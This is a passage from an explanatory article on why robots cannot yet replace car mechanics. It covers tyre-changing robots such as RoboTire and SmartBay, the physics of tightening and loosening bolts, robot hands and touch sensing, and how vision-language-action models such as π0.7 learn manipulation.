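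RoboTire had also prepared for far more sales than it made. On the podcast, Darolfi described a site of about 110,000 square feet and a target of around 100 systems a year, with 13 on order. When it filed, the company had $585 in cash and $12.7 million in liabilities. It listed $12.3 million in assets, but $8 million of that was its own valuation of its patents. Its largest unsecured debt, $3.3 million, was to the owner of Discount Tire, which had led its 2022 funding round. So at least two of the five working systems were in its main backer's shops, which makes them weak evidence that other garages would pay the full price.

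The petition gives no cause beyond the company's "serious financial condition", so any explanation is partly a guess. Most likely, the machine was expensive, took up a lot of space, and needed a higher volume of tyres than most shops sell. Differences between cars probably made this worse. Darolfi said the bigger challenges were winter rust and cars that had stood unused for a long time, both of which affect the wheel nuts, which SmartBay does not handle.

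Another startup, PitPro Automation, has a machine that takes off whole wheels and replaces them with wheels that already have tyres on them, from a carousel beside the car. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Tired of tire service?*, it combines an ordinary alignment lift with two robots that move on overhead frames, and the company claims it can change all four wheels in 15 minutes. A technician still controls the lift and positions the jacks. Someone has to mount and balance the tyres beforehand, so the claimed time covers less work than RoboTire's or SmartBay's.

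### Oil, batteries, inspection and paint

To change a car's oil, a machine has to reach the drain plug and the oil filter, which are harder to find than the parts involved in a tyre change. Carmakers put the filter in different places, and a reader of The Truth About Cars who had worked for eight years at an oil-change chain said that some filters are deeply buried. In parts of Asia, scooter owners can use a station about the size of a vending machine that sucks out the old oil and pumps in new, but it does not replace the filter. A similar machine for cars could draw the oil out through the dipstick tube, as another reader suggested, and leave the filter to a technician. No robot that changes both oil and filter on ordinary cars appears to be in paid use.

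Demand for oil-change robots has also been shrinking. Kaleb Silver, a product manager at Hunter, told The Truth About Cars that such a robot would have been worth twice as much ten years earlier, when drivers changed their oil twice as often. Electric cars need no engine oil. Demand for tyre changes is growing, however, because electric cars wear out tyres up to 30% faster, according to Automated Tire.

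Battery swapping is the most automated of these jobs. Nio, a Chinese maker of electric cars, runs thousands of stations where drivers pay to exchange an empty battery for a charged one in a few minutes. The car parks over an opening in the floor, and a machine underneath undoes the bolts, lowers the battery and raises a charged one into place. The machine has to do little searching because Nio designed the car, the battery and the station to fit each other. This makes the process reliable, but the station can serve only cars built for it. Better Place, an earlier battery-swapping company, went bankrupt in 2013 after building stations for a single Renault model that few people bought.

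Inspecting a car by camera needs no contact with it, which makes it easier to automate than any repair. Volvo announced that some of its American dealers would use cameras and AI from the Israeli company UVeye to check customers' cars, including the tyres and the underside, according to IoT World Today's *Robotic Tire Changing System Cuts Install Time*. A person still has to confirm what the system flags and do the repair. Cameras can find a worn tyre or a leak, but not a loose wheel bearing.

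Robots also repair paint, though mainly in factories. Ford and 3M developed a system in which cameras find defects in a new car's finish and a robot sands and polishes them, according to Electronics360. The article suggests that the same technology could fix damage on customers' cars, but it gives no example of a body shop doing so. Crash damage is much harder to repair than a speck in fresh paint, because every dent is different and someone has to straighten or replace the panel, fill it, and match a colour that has faded for years. A robot could probably take over sanding the filled panel first, because the surface is exposed and the forces are small.

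### Why the machines do not add up to a mechanic

The machines that work each do one narrow job, and their designers have removed as much variation as they could, by holding the car on a lift, leaving the wheel nuts alone or building the car to suit the machine. A person deals with the variation that remains, which in a tyre shop includes corroded fixings, damaged wheels, non-standard parts and faulty pressure sensors (Henderson, 2026, *SmartBay and RoboTire Put Tyre Fitting Automation in Focus*).

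Building a separate machine for each of a mechanic's jobs becomes less economical with each one added, because fewer jobs share the cost of the machine. A busy garage may change tyres on thousands of cars a year. Suppose it also replaces 50 water pumps a year and leases a water-pump machine at SmartBay's price. To cover the lease, the machine would have to save $1,176 on every pump, which is about 49 hours of a technician's pay at $24 an hour. Most types of repair are closer in frequency to water-pump replacements than to tyre changes.

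Separate machines also leave gaps between jobs. If a tyre machine's camera shows a torn rubber boot, someone has to decide what to do, move the car to another bay and do the repair. The garage therefore still needs a mechanic for the most varied work. The machines raise the garage's output by freeing skilled people from lifting tyres, but the need for a mechanic limits how much labour they can replace.

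Using one lift and one set of arms for several jobs would spread their cost. Darolfi hoped to add brakes, then suspension and more inspection, to the same RoboTire bay by changing the tool on the end of the arm. He admitted that the company had not really designed this yet, and brake work introduces variation that his machine mostly avoided. A general-purpose robot would take the idea further, spreading its cost over every job in the garage.

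Carmakers could also make cars easier to service. One reader of The Truth About Cars proposed standard ports for draining and filling oil, in roughly the same place on every car, but others doubted that manufacturers would pay for them. Even if they did, it would take well over a decade for most cars on the road to have them. Operators of large fleets have a better reason to try, because they own many of the same vehicle and bring them to the same place. Henderson expects fleet service centres, large tyre chains and high-volume dealerships to buy tyre robots first.

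None of the tyre machines described here has reached the first milestone, the automated service bay. SmartBay comes closest, with tyre changing, balancing and a visual inspection in one station, but its operator has to step in on every car, and the milestone allows this for only one car in ten. Existing robots seem able to do the steps left to the operator, since the machine has already located the wheel. Chalofsky told Oitzman that a future version might automate the whole process. If it does, stations like this could plausibly take over much of the planned work on nearly new cars, which accounts for most visits to dealers.

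Old cars are different because their parts may have rusted. One reader of The Truth About Cars could not imagine a robot removing a rusted plug from an old pickup truck. Another replied that the robot could slowly increase the torque until the plug came loose, and report an error if the force reached a set limit. That design is sensible if a person is on call, but a robot that replaced the mechanic would still have to get the plug out.

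## Force, hands and touch

A drain plug is a threaded fastener, like the nuts and bolts that hold most of a car together. At least seven of the thirty steps in the brake-pad job involve loosening, starting or tightening these fasteners, so a robot that repairs cars has to be good at turning them without damaging anything.

### What keeps a bolt tight

A bolt behaves like a very stiff spring. Tightening stretches it slightly, and its pull clamps the parts together. This clamping force stops the parts from moving against each other. Such movement is arguably the most common way that structural joints fail, according to Archer's *Understanding the Nut Factor in Threaded-Fastener Torque-Tension Relationship*.

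Clamping force is hard to measure in a garage, so carmakers specify a torque instead. Torque is turning effort, and it equals the force on the end of the wrench multiplied by the wrench's length. Engineers relate torque to clamping force with a short formula:

$$T = K \times D \times F$$

Here $T$ is the torque, $D$ is the bolt's diameter and $F$ is the clamping force. The nut factor $K$ covers all the friction in the joint. Archer calls it a fudge factor, because engineers find it by experiment and cannot derive it from first principles.

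Suppose a mechanic tightens a wheel nut on a 12 mm stud to 100 newton-metres (N·m), slightly below the usual range that Rick's Free Auto Repair Advice gives for steel wheels. If $K$ is 0.2, the clamping force is

$$F = \frac{T}{K \times D} = \frac{100}{0.2 \times 0.012} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ N}$$

This is 42 kilonewtons (kN), the weight of a little over four tonnes. If loosening the nut takes the same torque, a mechanic pushing on the end of a half-metre bar needs a force of 100 / 0.5 = 200 N, about the effort of holding up a 20 kg weight.

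Most of the torque goes into overcoming friction. For a 12 mm screw with typical friction, Archer calculates that each extra kilonewton of clamping force takes 2.56 N·m of torque. Only 0.28 N·m of this stretches the screw, while 0.93 N·m overcomes friction in the threads and 1.35 N·m overcomes friction under the head. A modest change in friction therefore changes the clamping force a lot. In *Fastener Torque*, part of a NASA design manual, Barrett (1990) notes that engineers commonly assume a $K$ of 0.2, but that 0.15 is more realistic for steel on steel. At 0.15, the same 100 N·m would clamp the wheel with 56 kN, a third more than at 0.2.

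Barrett estimates that a mechanic gets within 35% of the intended clamping force when tightening by feel and within 25% with a torque wrench. Clamping force varies by about 10% even in bench tests with identical parts, according to Archer, and it varied by 60% in a test of a real joint with six bolts. A robot with a good digital wrench would apply torque more accurately than most mechanics, but neither could determine the clamping force precisely. Detecting dirt would help the robot more than accurate torque would, because the same torque clamps a greasy nut harder than a dirty one. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, points out that an ordinary click wrench cannot separate friction from clamping force.

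### Undoing an old bolt

A clean bolt is easier to loosen than to tighten, because the stretched bolt helps push the nut back down the slope of the thread. Parikhaah (2018), in *Study of Fluid Penetration and Lubrication in a Threaded Contact*, a doctoral thesis, gives formulas for both directions. In simplified form they are

$$T_{\text{tighten}} = F\,(f + s) \qquad T_{\text{loosen}} = F\,(f - s)$$

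where $f$ is the friction, in the threads and under the head together, and $s$ is the stretching term, which depends only on how steep the thread is. In Archer's example, $f$ is 2.28 N·m and $s$ is 0.28 N·m for each kilonewton. Tightening that screw to 100 N·m gives a clamping force of 39 kN, and loosening it takes 78 N·m, or 156 N on the half-metre bar.

Rust raises the loosening torque by roughening the threads, which increases friction. Parikhaah did not test rusted bolts, but suppose rust doubles the friction in the threads and under the head. The stretching term stays the same, so the loosening torque rises to 39 × (4.56 − 0.28), or about 167 N·m, and the mechanic has to push with more than 330 N. Parikhaah also describes a separate cause of seizure, in which tiny high spots on the two threads can weld together under heavy pressure without any heat.

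Penetrating oil reduces the friction but doesn't free the welded spots. Parikhaah tightened clean 10 mm bolts, let five commercial oils soak in and measured the torque needed to undo them. The friction coefficient in the threads fell from about 0.25 to between 0.17 and 0.18 after five minutes, mostly in the first 100 seconds. A robot could easily do this by spraying every bolt it expects to undo and working on something else while the oil soaks in.

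It is hard to know when to stop pushing on a stuck bolt. A bolt snaps when the stuck threads hold one end still while the wrench twists the other. The head turns a little whether the bolt is coming free or about to break, so camera images are not always enough to distinguish the two. Recording both torque and angle at the wrench gives better evidence. When a bolt comes free, the torque rises to a sharp peak and then drops. When the steel starts to give way, the torque levels off while the head keeps turning. A mechanic feels this difference through the wrench, but an instrument could measure it more consistently.

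The instrument's readings can still be ambiguous. If the socket slips on a rounded head, the torque also drops suddenly, so the robot would have to check that the bolt had turned. Long extension bars twist too, which makes the angle reading less accurate. One reader of The Truth About Cars proposed a design that raises the torque slowly up to a fixed limit, but a limit low enough to avoid breaking the weakest bolt would leave many sound bolts stuck.

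### Starting a thread

Putting a bolt back requires much less force but more sensitivity. If the bolt enters its hole at a slight tilt, its thread cuts across the thread in the hole instead of following it, which mechanics call cross-threading. For the first turn or so the bolt feels only slightly stiff, and the mechanic can back it out and try again. If the mechanic keeps turning, the bolt cuts a new, weaker path, and the mechanic may have to re-cut the thread in the hole or replace the part.

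Technicians start fasteners with their fingers. In Transport Topics' *Preparation Is as Important as Force When Setting Torque on Truck Wheels*, a truck specialist advises starting wheel nuts by hand to feel whether they are cross-threading. Touch also helps technicians inspect parts. Another specialist says that if a loosened nut comes off easily by hand, the nut and stud are probably in good condition.

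These forces are tiny compared with those of the final tightening. If a thumb and finger each push sideways with 10 N on opposite sides of a 12 mm bolt, they turn it with 0.12 N·m. Tightening to 100 N·m takes over 800 times as much torque. A robot needs to detect small changes in the light forces and withstand the heavy ones, but a force sensor tough enough for heavy work is usually less sensitive to light touches. People avoid this problem by turning the bolt with their fingers at first and then using a wrench.

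### What power tools change

Power tools do most of the heavy turning. A spinning weight inside an impact wrench turns the socket with many strong but very short blows a second, so the person holding the tool feels little steady twist. A robot using one would have to carry the tool, line up the socket, keep it pressed onto the nut, and stop in time, but it would not need to push with 200 N.

The final tightening is better done with a different tool, partly because impact wrenches are imprecise. Barrett puts an impact wrench's torque accuracy at 10 to 30% of full scale, compared with 1% or better for a digital torque wrench. Impact wrenches also make cross-threading worse, since they have enough torque to force a tilted bolt in, and their hammering hides the slight stiffness that would otherwise be a warning.

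Steady electric drivers can control torque more precisely, but a driver that applies 100 N·m to a nut also applies 100 N·m to the robot's wrist, unless the robot braces the tool against something solid, such as the next wheel nut. There is plenty to brace against on a wheel, but not always behind an engine. Some bolts are in places too small for any power tool, so the robot would have to pull on a hand wrench, as a person does.

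### Arms

An arm that pulls with 200 N in any direction needs roughly the strength to hold up 20 kg plus its own gripper and tool. The load on its joints depends on reach. If the hand is 0.8 m from the shoulder and pushes at right angles to the arm, the shoulder joint has to supply 200 × 0.8 = 160 N·m, on top of what it needs to hold up the arm. For the rusty bolt above, the shoulder would have to supply about 270 N·m.

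Industrial robots can exert such forces. RoboTire's large arms lifted whole wheels off cars. But stronger joints need bigger motors and gears, which make an arm thicker and harder to fit inside the wheel arch, where the caliper bolt is. A mechanic puts a long bar on the bolt and leans on it from outside the arch. A robot could do the same if its base is heavy enough or fixed to the floor, but a light robot on wheels might push itself away from the car.

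Besides strength, a robot arm needs six joints to put a wrench at any position and angle within its reach. With seven, like the human arm, it can move its elbow around an obstacle such as the suspension while keeping its hand still.

### Hands

The usual robot hand is a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that move together and apart. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this has been the dominant design since the 1960s. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells over 1,000 varieties. Over several decades, many groups have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, none has been robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Brooks has built robots for decades, but he also has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does not make humanoids.

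A gripper can hold a bolt firmly, but turning it is awkward. A mechanic rolls the bolt between thumb and fingers while the forearm stays still. A gripper has to rotate the whole wrist in line with the bolt, then let go, turn back and grip again when the wrist reaches its limit. Screwing a 12 mm bolt 20 mm into its hole takes about 11 turns, so a wrist that can make one full turn at a time needs about 11 separate grips, each of which can knock the bolt out of line. If a suspension strut sits directly in front of the bolt, the wrist may not fit at all.

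Grippers also have trouble changing how they hold an object. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for robots, gives the example of an Allen key, an L-shaped tool for screws with a hexagonal socket. Pinching is the easiest way to pick up the key, but driving a screw with it usually takes a different grip. A person shifts the key within the hand without thinking about it, while a gripper is mostly limited to letting it slide between its jaws, often by pressing it against a table.

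Special tools avoid some of these problems. Instead of gripping a bolt directly, a robot can hold a motorised shaft with a magnetic socket that holds and turns the bolt. This works for bolts that the robot can reach in a straight line, but not for brake springs or plastic clips, which a mechanic has to squeeze, bend and hook at the same time. A general repair robot would also need many such tools.

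Garages are harder on robot hands than laboratories are. Soft fingertips grip well, but rust, brake dust and sharp metal edges damage them, and oil makes them slip. Mechanics wear gloves for the same reasons. A robot could have cheap, replaceable fingertips, as long as they didn't contain expensive sensors.

### What people feel

Human hands are useful largely because of what they sense. Brooks cites a 1979 study by Roland Johansson, of Umeå University in Sweden, that put the number of touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand at about 17,000, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. There are four main types. One responds to steady pressure and lets a person feel edges and shapes. Another detects the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Of the two deeper types, one responds to stretching of the skin and the other to vibrations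 from further away, such as those that travel along a tool. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how hard the arm is pulling.

Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show how much feeling in the fingertips contributes to handling small objects. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with only her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, and takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, then cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table. She eventually gets hold of one and fumbles to turn it round before lighting it.

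She could still see, feel with the rest of her hand, and sense the forces in her muscles. A robot with cameras and force sensors in its arm, but no sensors in its fingers, is in a similar position. This was a demonstration with one person, and a robot might learn to compensate better than someone whose fingers have just gone numb. She could also still do the task without fingertip touch, though much more slowly and clumsily. A garage could tolerate a slow robot, but a dropped bolt may fall somewhere that takes an hour to reach.

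### How robots sense contact

Robots have four main ways of sensing that they are touching something.

| Method | What it measures | What it does not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | How hard each joint is working, since a motor draws more current when it turns against resistance | Light contact, because friction in the gears hides it |
| Force sensor in the wrist | The total push and twist between arm and hand | Which finger is touching what, or that the elbow is resting on the bumper |
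| Camera-based fingertip | How a soft pad deforms, seen by a tiny camera behind it, including the first signs of slip | Anything outside the small patch in contact |
| Electronic skin | Pressure at many points over a larger area | Details finer than the gaps between the points |

A wrist sensor is probably enough for tightening with a wrench, because the tool carries the forces to the wrist, but it is less useful for finding a missing clip by touch. Camera-based fingertip sensors can detect the shape of a clip, but Xiang and colleagues suspect that robots do not make better use of them partly because of their limited coverage.

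Electronic skin covers more area but is still coarse. *LuxTac* (2026) describes a flexible skin with sensing points 4.4 to 4.8 mm apart, each of which measures force in three directions. A fingertip pad of about 2 cm² would fit only nine or ten of these points, where a person has 1,000 receptors. The comparison is rough, since a human receptor does not measure force in three directions. Still, a worn thread or a split in a rubber boot could easily fall between two points.

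### Experiments with robot touch

Adding touch often makes robots much better at fitting parts together. In the *LuxTac* experiments, a robot pushed a peg into a hole in 6 of 15 attempts using vision alone, and in 13 of 15 when it also had a touch-sensing skin. The skin made almost no difference when the robot had to sort smooth cubes from dotted ones (6 of 15 against 5 of 15), perhaps because the dots were finer than the gaps between sensing points.

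*TacMind* (2026) tested three systems on six real tasks, including fitting gears and plugging in connectors. Its own system, which uses touch, succeeded 77.5% of the time on average. An earlier system with touch succeeded 60% of the time, and π0.5, a general robot model that works from camera images, 19.2%. Without touch, the robot had difficulty detecting when the plug was blocked and moving it to the right place. Even the best system succeeded in only 45% of attempts with a USB plug and 55% with a power plug.

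Turning a nut is probably easier for robots than starting it on the bolt. In *Symmetry-Aware Fusion of Vision and Tactile Sensing via Bilateral Force Priors* (2026), a controller that used only touch screwed a nut onto a bolt in every trial, probably in simulation. But the test left out lifting the nut and lining it up with the bolt, and according to the paper, including these steps would probably make vision necessary again. Turning still depends on touch. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a robot hand turned nuts of several shapes, but without touch it often drifted out of line with the bolt, and the nut then stopped turning.

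Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested threading on a real robot in *MDF++*. Their system predicts what the robot will see and feel next as well as what it should do. They train its image-processing part to help predict touch, force and movement, so that it learns to focus on where parts will meet and ignore details such as background colours. On two real threading tasks, screwing in a bolt and fitting a nut, the system outperformed an earlier video-based one by 29%. In simulation it threaded a nut 92% of the time, but a version without this training did equally well. The large gains from the training in simulation were in sorting balls by touch and finding an object inside a closed container.

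*RATE* (2026) also measured how gently the robot worked. It counted a success as safe only if the soft fingertip's deformation stayed within a set limit. Its results are in the last three rows of the table of success rates for systems with touch on real robots.

| Task | Source | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Peg into hole | *LuxTac* | 13 of 15 |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | *RATE* | 17 of 20, all within the limit |
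| USB plug | *RATE* | 15 of 20, of which 14 within the limit |
| Power plug | *RATE* | 12 of 20, of which 10 within the limit |

The robot inserted the power plug gently only half the time. On a car, forcing an electrical connector can bend a pin and create a new fault. Failing to plug in one connector in four would also be unacceptable for a mechanic. These figures come from small trials on a few objects.

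Xiang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested two vision-only methods and two that add touch on six everyday tasks. The vision-only methods struggled to notice or react to contact, but adding touch did not meaningfully improve performance. They suggest that the sensors' coverage was limited and that the methods had difficulty turning touch readings into suitable movements. One likely reason for this difficulty is how people record the training examples. According to *Spatially anchored Tactile Awareness for Robust Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), people who control a robot remotely feel contact only as vibration, so they work mainly by sight, and the robot learns to do the same. Brooks argues that robots trained without good touch data will not become dexterous.

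Some robots do well with little or no sense of touch. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that put a key in a lock and turned it without any force sensing, though it took about five times as long as a person. The robot seems to have trained on those particular locks. Epoch AI also cites an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. Touch is probably most valuable when parts vary or the robot cannot see them, and both are common in car repair.

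*TACTIC* (2026), which tested robots on tightening a nut, notes that there is no clear visual sign that a nut is tight, so the robot has to feel the nut start to slip in its grip. On a car, a torque wrench solves this problem. No equally simple tool detects the early signs of cross-threading, so robots will probably need sensitive fingertips for starting bolts before they need them for tightening bolts.

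None of these results involves a seized bolt. Loosening one is harder to practise than plugging in a connector, because a failed attempt can destroy the bolt. Rust would also be difficult to simulate accurately, since even clean nuts and bolts are hard to simulate efficiently. But practising on real bolts could be cheap, because scrapyards have many cars with rusted bolts that don't need to be saved.

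## How robots learn to handle objects

Practising on scrapped cars would help only a robot that can learn. Most factory robots cannot, so engineers program them. For a weld, the engineer enters its position and plans a path to it that avoids obstacles. Software calculates the angle each joint of the arm needs at every point on the path, and motors turn the joints to those angles.

This works when the engineer knows the part and its position in advance. Cameras relax the requirement a little, since software can use them to find a wheel and aim the arms at it, as RoboTire's system did. But brakes also vary in ways that change what the robot should do. Suppose ten features of a brake can each be in one of two states, such as a clip that is present or missing, or a bolt head that is sound or rounded. The engineer's rules would have to work for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and for any variation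 nobody thought to include.

### Copying a person

In imitation learning, a neural network learns from recordings of people doing the task, so nobody has to write the rules. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up with two six-jointed arms, a two-fingered gripper on each arm, a camera between the arms and another on each wrist. A person teleoperates the arms, which receive new target positions 50 times a second.

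Each training example contains the camera images and joint positions at one moment in a recording, a written instruction such as "unhook the upper spring", and the person's next commands to the robot. One recording of the 43-minute brake-pad job would yield about 130,000 examples, though neighbouring ones would be nearly identical.

Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the person's commands. The simplest measure of the mismatch, called the loss, is the average squared difference:

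$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $o_i$ contains the images and joint positions in example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the instruction, $a_i$ is the person's command, and $\pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i)$ is the network's prediction. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts.

A network can score well on the recordings and still fail on the robot, because its own mistakes change the images it gets next. Suppose it puts the gripper 2 mm to the left of where the person would have put it. The next image then differs slightly from any in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse and moves the gripper further off. Eventually the bolt is pressing on the rim of its hole, and no recording shows how to recover.

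A simple model shows how fast this adds up. Let the network make $T$ decisions in a row, with a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a bad one each time. If the robot recovered at once from every mistake, it would make about $\varepsilon T$ bad decisions. If it never recovers, a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the later steps too, and the expected number is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

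A robot that works for 20 seconds at 50 decisions a second makes 1,000 decisions, so $T$ is 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, a robot that recovers from its mistakes makes 0.1 bad decisions on average, and one that never recovers makes about 50.

Recordings of recoveries from mistakes help robots learn. An operator can watch the robot work, take over when it goes wrong and add the correction to the training data. Amin and colleagues do this, but they warn that taking over is disruptive and that even experts cannot correct subtle faults such as general slowness. A robot that imitates perfectly is still only as good as its demonstrations. In car repair, a mechanic would give those demonstrations through a remote-controlled gripper, and would do the job worse than by hand.

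### Predicting a second of movement at once

Engineers can reduce the build-up of errors by having the network make fewer decisions. Instead of one command, it predicts a short sequence called an action chunk:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

The notation comes from *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), which notes that chunks also make the robot's movements smoother. *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, builds on a system in which $H$ is 50, or one second of movement. The robot carries out about the first 20 commands and then predicts a new chunk from new images.

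Twenty seconds of work now takes 50 decisions instead of 1,000. In the simple model, this cuts the share of spoiled time from about 5% to 0.25%. This estimate is optimistic, because a chunk is more likely than a single command to contain a mistake.

The drawback is that the robot does not react to anything new while it carries out a chunk. A chunk of twenty commands lasts 0.4 seconds. A tool turning a bolt at one revolution per second makes 0.4 of a turn in that time, so the robot gets only two or three chances to detect cross-threading in the first turn, though it would get more with a slower tool.

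### From images and words to movement

Early imitation systems learned each task from scratch. Developers now usually start from a robot foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and adapt it to particular robots and tasks. According to Epoch AI, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks does this. When the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models each trained on a single task, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks.

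A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model that has learned to connect words with objects from internet images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. RT-2, an early example, dates from 2023, and Physical Intelligence's π0 followed in October 2024. According to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), π0 introduced the separate movement-generating part that many later models use.

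Its successor π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in detail, is a good example of how current models work.

| Feature | π0.7 |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model | About 4 billion parameters, starting from Google's Gemma 3 |
| Action expert, which generates the movements | 860 million parameters |
| Input | Up to four cameras with a few seconds of earlier images, joint positions, and text |
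| Output | A chunk of 50 commands, usually one second of movement |
| Commands used before the next prediction | 15 or 25 |
| Computing time per chunk | 38 to 127 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 chip |

Physical Intelligence trained the model on demonstrations in which people remotely controlled many types of robot in laboratories and homes, and on recordings of robots run by earlier models. It also used video from cameras worn by people, and images and text from the web. Amin and colleagues report that the company pretrained its previous model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

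Many of the π0.7 recordings show slow or failed attempts. Copying these would normally make a robot worse, so people label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this by training models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of their shirt-folding data. With the labels, the models kept improving as the data grew, but without them, adding poorer recordings could make the models worse. This method would suit garages, where apprentices could record many jobs of uneven quality.

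### Turning noise into movement

Minimizing squared error can teach a robot to average the movements it was shown, even when the average is a bad movement. Suppose that, in a wheel arch, half of the recorded mechanics moved a hand 30 mm to the left of the brake hose and half moved 30 mm to the right. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0 mm, which would send the robot's hand into the hose.

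Many current models avoid this with flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into a movement step by step. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with noise $\omega$ of the same size:

$$x_\eta = \eta A + (1 - \eta)\,\omega$$

The mixing level $\eta$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network $v_\theta$ gets the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Leaving out a weighting factor and reversing the sign convention, the loss that Amin and colleagues use is

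$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (A - \omega) - v_\theta(x_\eta, \eta, o, \ell) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over recordings, noise and mixing levels.

Take one number in the chunk. If the recorded value is 30 mm and the noise is −10 mm, the halfway mixture is 10 mm and the correct direction is +40 mm. To generate a movement, the robot starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a fraction of the way in the predicted direction. π0.7 takes five steps:

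$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{5}\,v_\theta(x, \eta, o, \ell)$$

If the value starts at −10 mm and the prediction stays at +40 mm, the value moves in five steps to −2, 6, 14, 22 and 30 mm. With two recorded routes, the early predictions are a compromise between them. Once the half-finished movement is nearer to one route, the predictions point toward that route, so the hand passes the hose on either the left or the right. According to *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, the starting noise alone decides which side when the images and instruction are the same, so the robot may do the same job differently each time.

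Diffusion, an older and closely related method, also removes noise in steps. Both methods take time because the action expert has to run once for each step. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* starts from the robot's recent movements instead of random noise.

### One cycle at the wheel

Suppose a robot running π0.7 has to start the caliper bolt in its thread. It repeats the following cycle two or three times a second.

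1. The computer collects the latest camera images and joint positions.
2. The vision-language model processes them with the instruction, "start the caliper bolt", and the request for high quality.
3. The action expert turns noise into 50 target positions.
4. Meanwhile, the arms carry on with the previous chunk. The computing delay is worth two to six commands, so the new chunk has to continue from movements already under way. Training includes simulated delays of up to 12 commands to prepare the model for this.
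5. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target. After 15 or 25 targets, the cycle starts again.

The model could help with much of the brake-pad job, because it can recognise a part from a description and reach for it wherever it is. It has no force sensor, however, and it outputs positions, not forces. The controller produces a force only because the arm lags behind its target. In its usual form, the torque at each joint is

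$$T = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed settings. Suppose $k_p$ at the shoulder is 1,000 N·m per radian (an invented figure). To supply the 160 N·m that a hard pull on a wrench takes, the model has to aim 0.16 radians beyond the arm's actual position. With the hand 0.8 m from the shoulder, the target is about 13 cm past the wrench. When the bolt comes free, the hand lunges towards that target.

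The cameras do not make up for the missing touch. π0.7 shrinks each image to 448 by 448 pixels. If the image covers 45 cm of the car, each pixel covers about 1 mm. A bolt that leans by 2 degrees is only 0.7 mm out of line over 20 mm, which is less than a pixel. A wrist camera gets closer, but Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that small contacts are hard to see even from there. In one of the company's tests, a robot had to line up an electric screwdriver with a screw 3 mm across. The base model could pick up the screwdriver but struggled to align it. The tip was about 10 cm from the gripper, so a one-degree error in the grip moved the tip by 1.7 mm, and the task allowed an error of less than 1 mm.

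To adapt a model to brake repair, a developer would record brake jobs done by teleoperation and fine-tune the model, meaning continue its training, on those recordings. According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of recordings per task for most of the difficult tasks in a 2025 challenge. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload recordings and fine-tune its models, so a maker of garage equipment could try adapting one to brake repair without building its own.

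The recordings might not have to come from the robot that does the work. Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding on small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then had π0.7 fold shirts with much heavier industrial arms, for which there were no folding recordings, and it did about as well as expert operators folding shirts with those arms for the first time. On the light arms, people often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, while π0.7 gripped from straight above with the heavy ones. This kind of transfer would be valuable in garages, which need strong arms that are harder to teleoperate precisely. But folding a shirt takes almost no force, and nobody knows yet whether skill at loosening stuck bolts would transfer as well.

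### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trying a task and getting a score for the result. Amin and colleagues apply it to a vision-language-action model.

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct it.
2. A separate network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. It treats failed attempts as extremely long.
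3. The software uses these estimates to score each stretch of movement.
4. The robot's model trains on all the attempts, with a label on each stretch that marks it as good or bad. When the robot works, the prompt asks for good movements.

In its simplest form, the score for a stretch of $N$ steps is

$$\text{score} = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}} - N$$

where $R$ is the estimated number of steps remaining. Suppose 400 steps remain when the robot reaches for the caliper bolt. If 300 remain after 50 steps, the score is 400 − 300 − 50 = +50, because the robot made more progress than expected. If it drops the bolt and the estimate rises to 700, the score is −350. On some of the hardest tasks that Amin and colleagues tried, one or more rounds of this roughly halved the failure rate.

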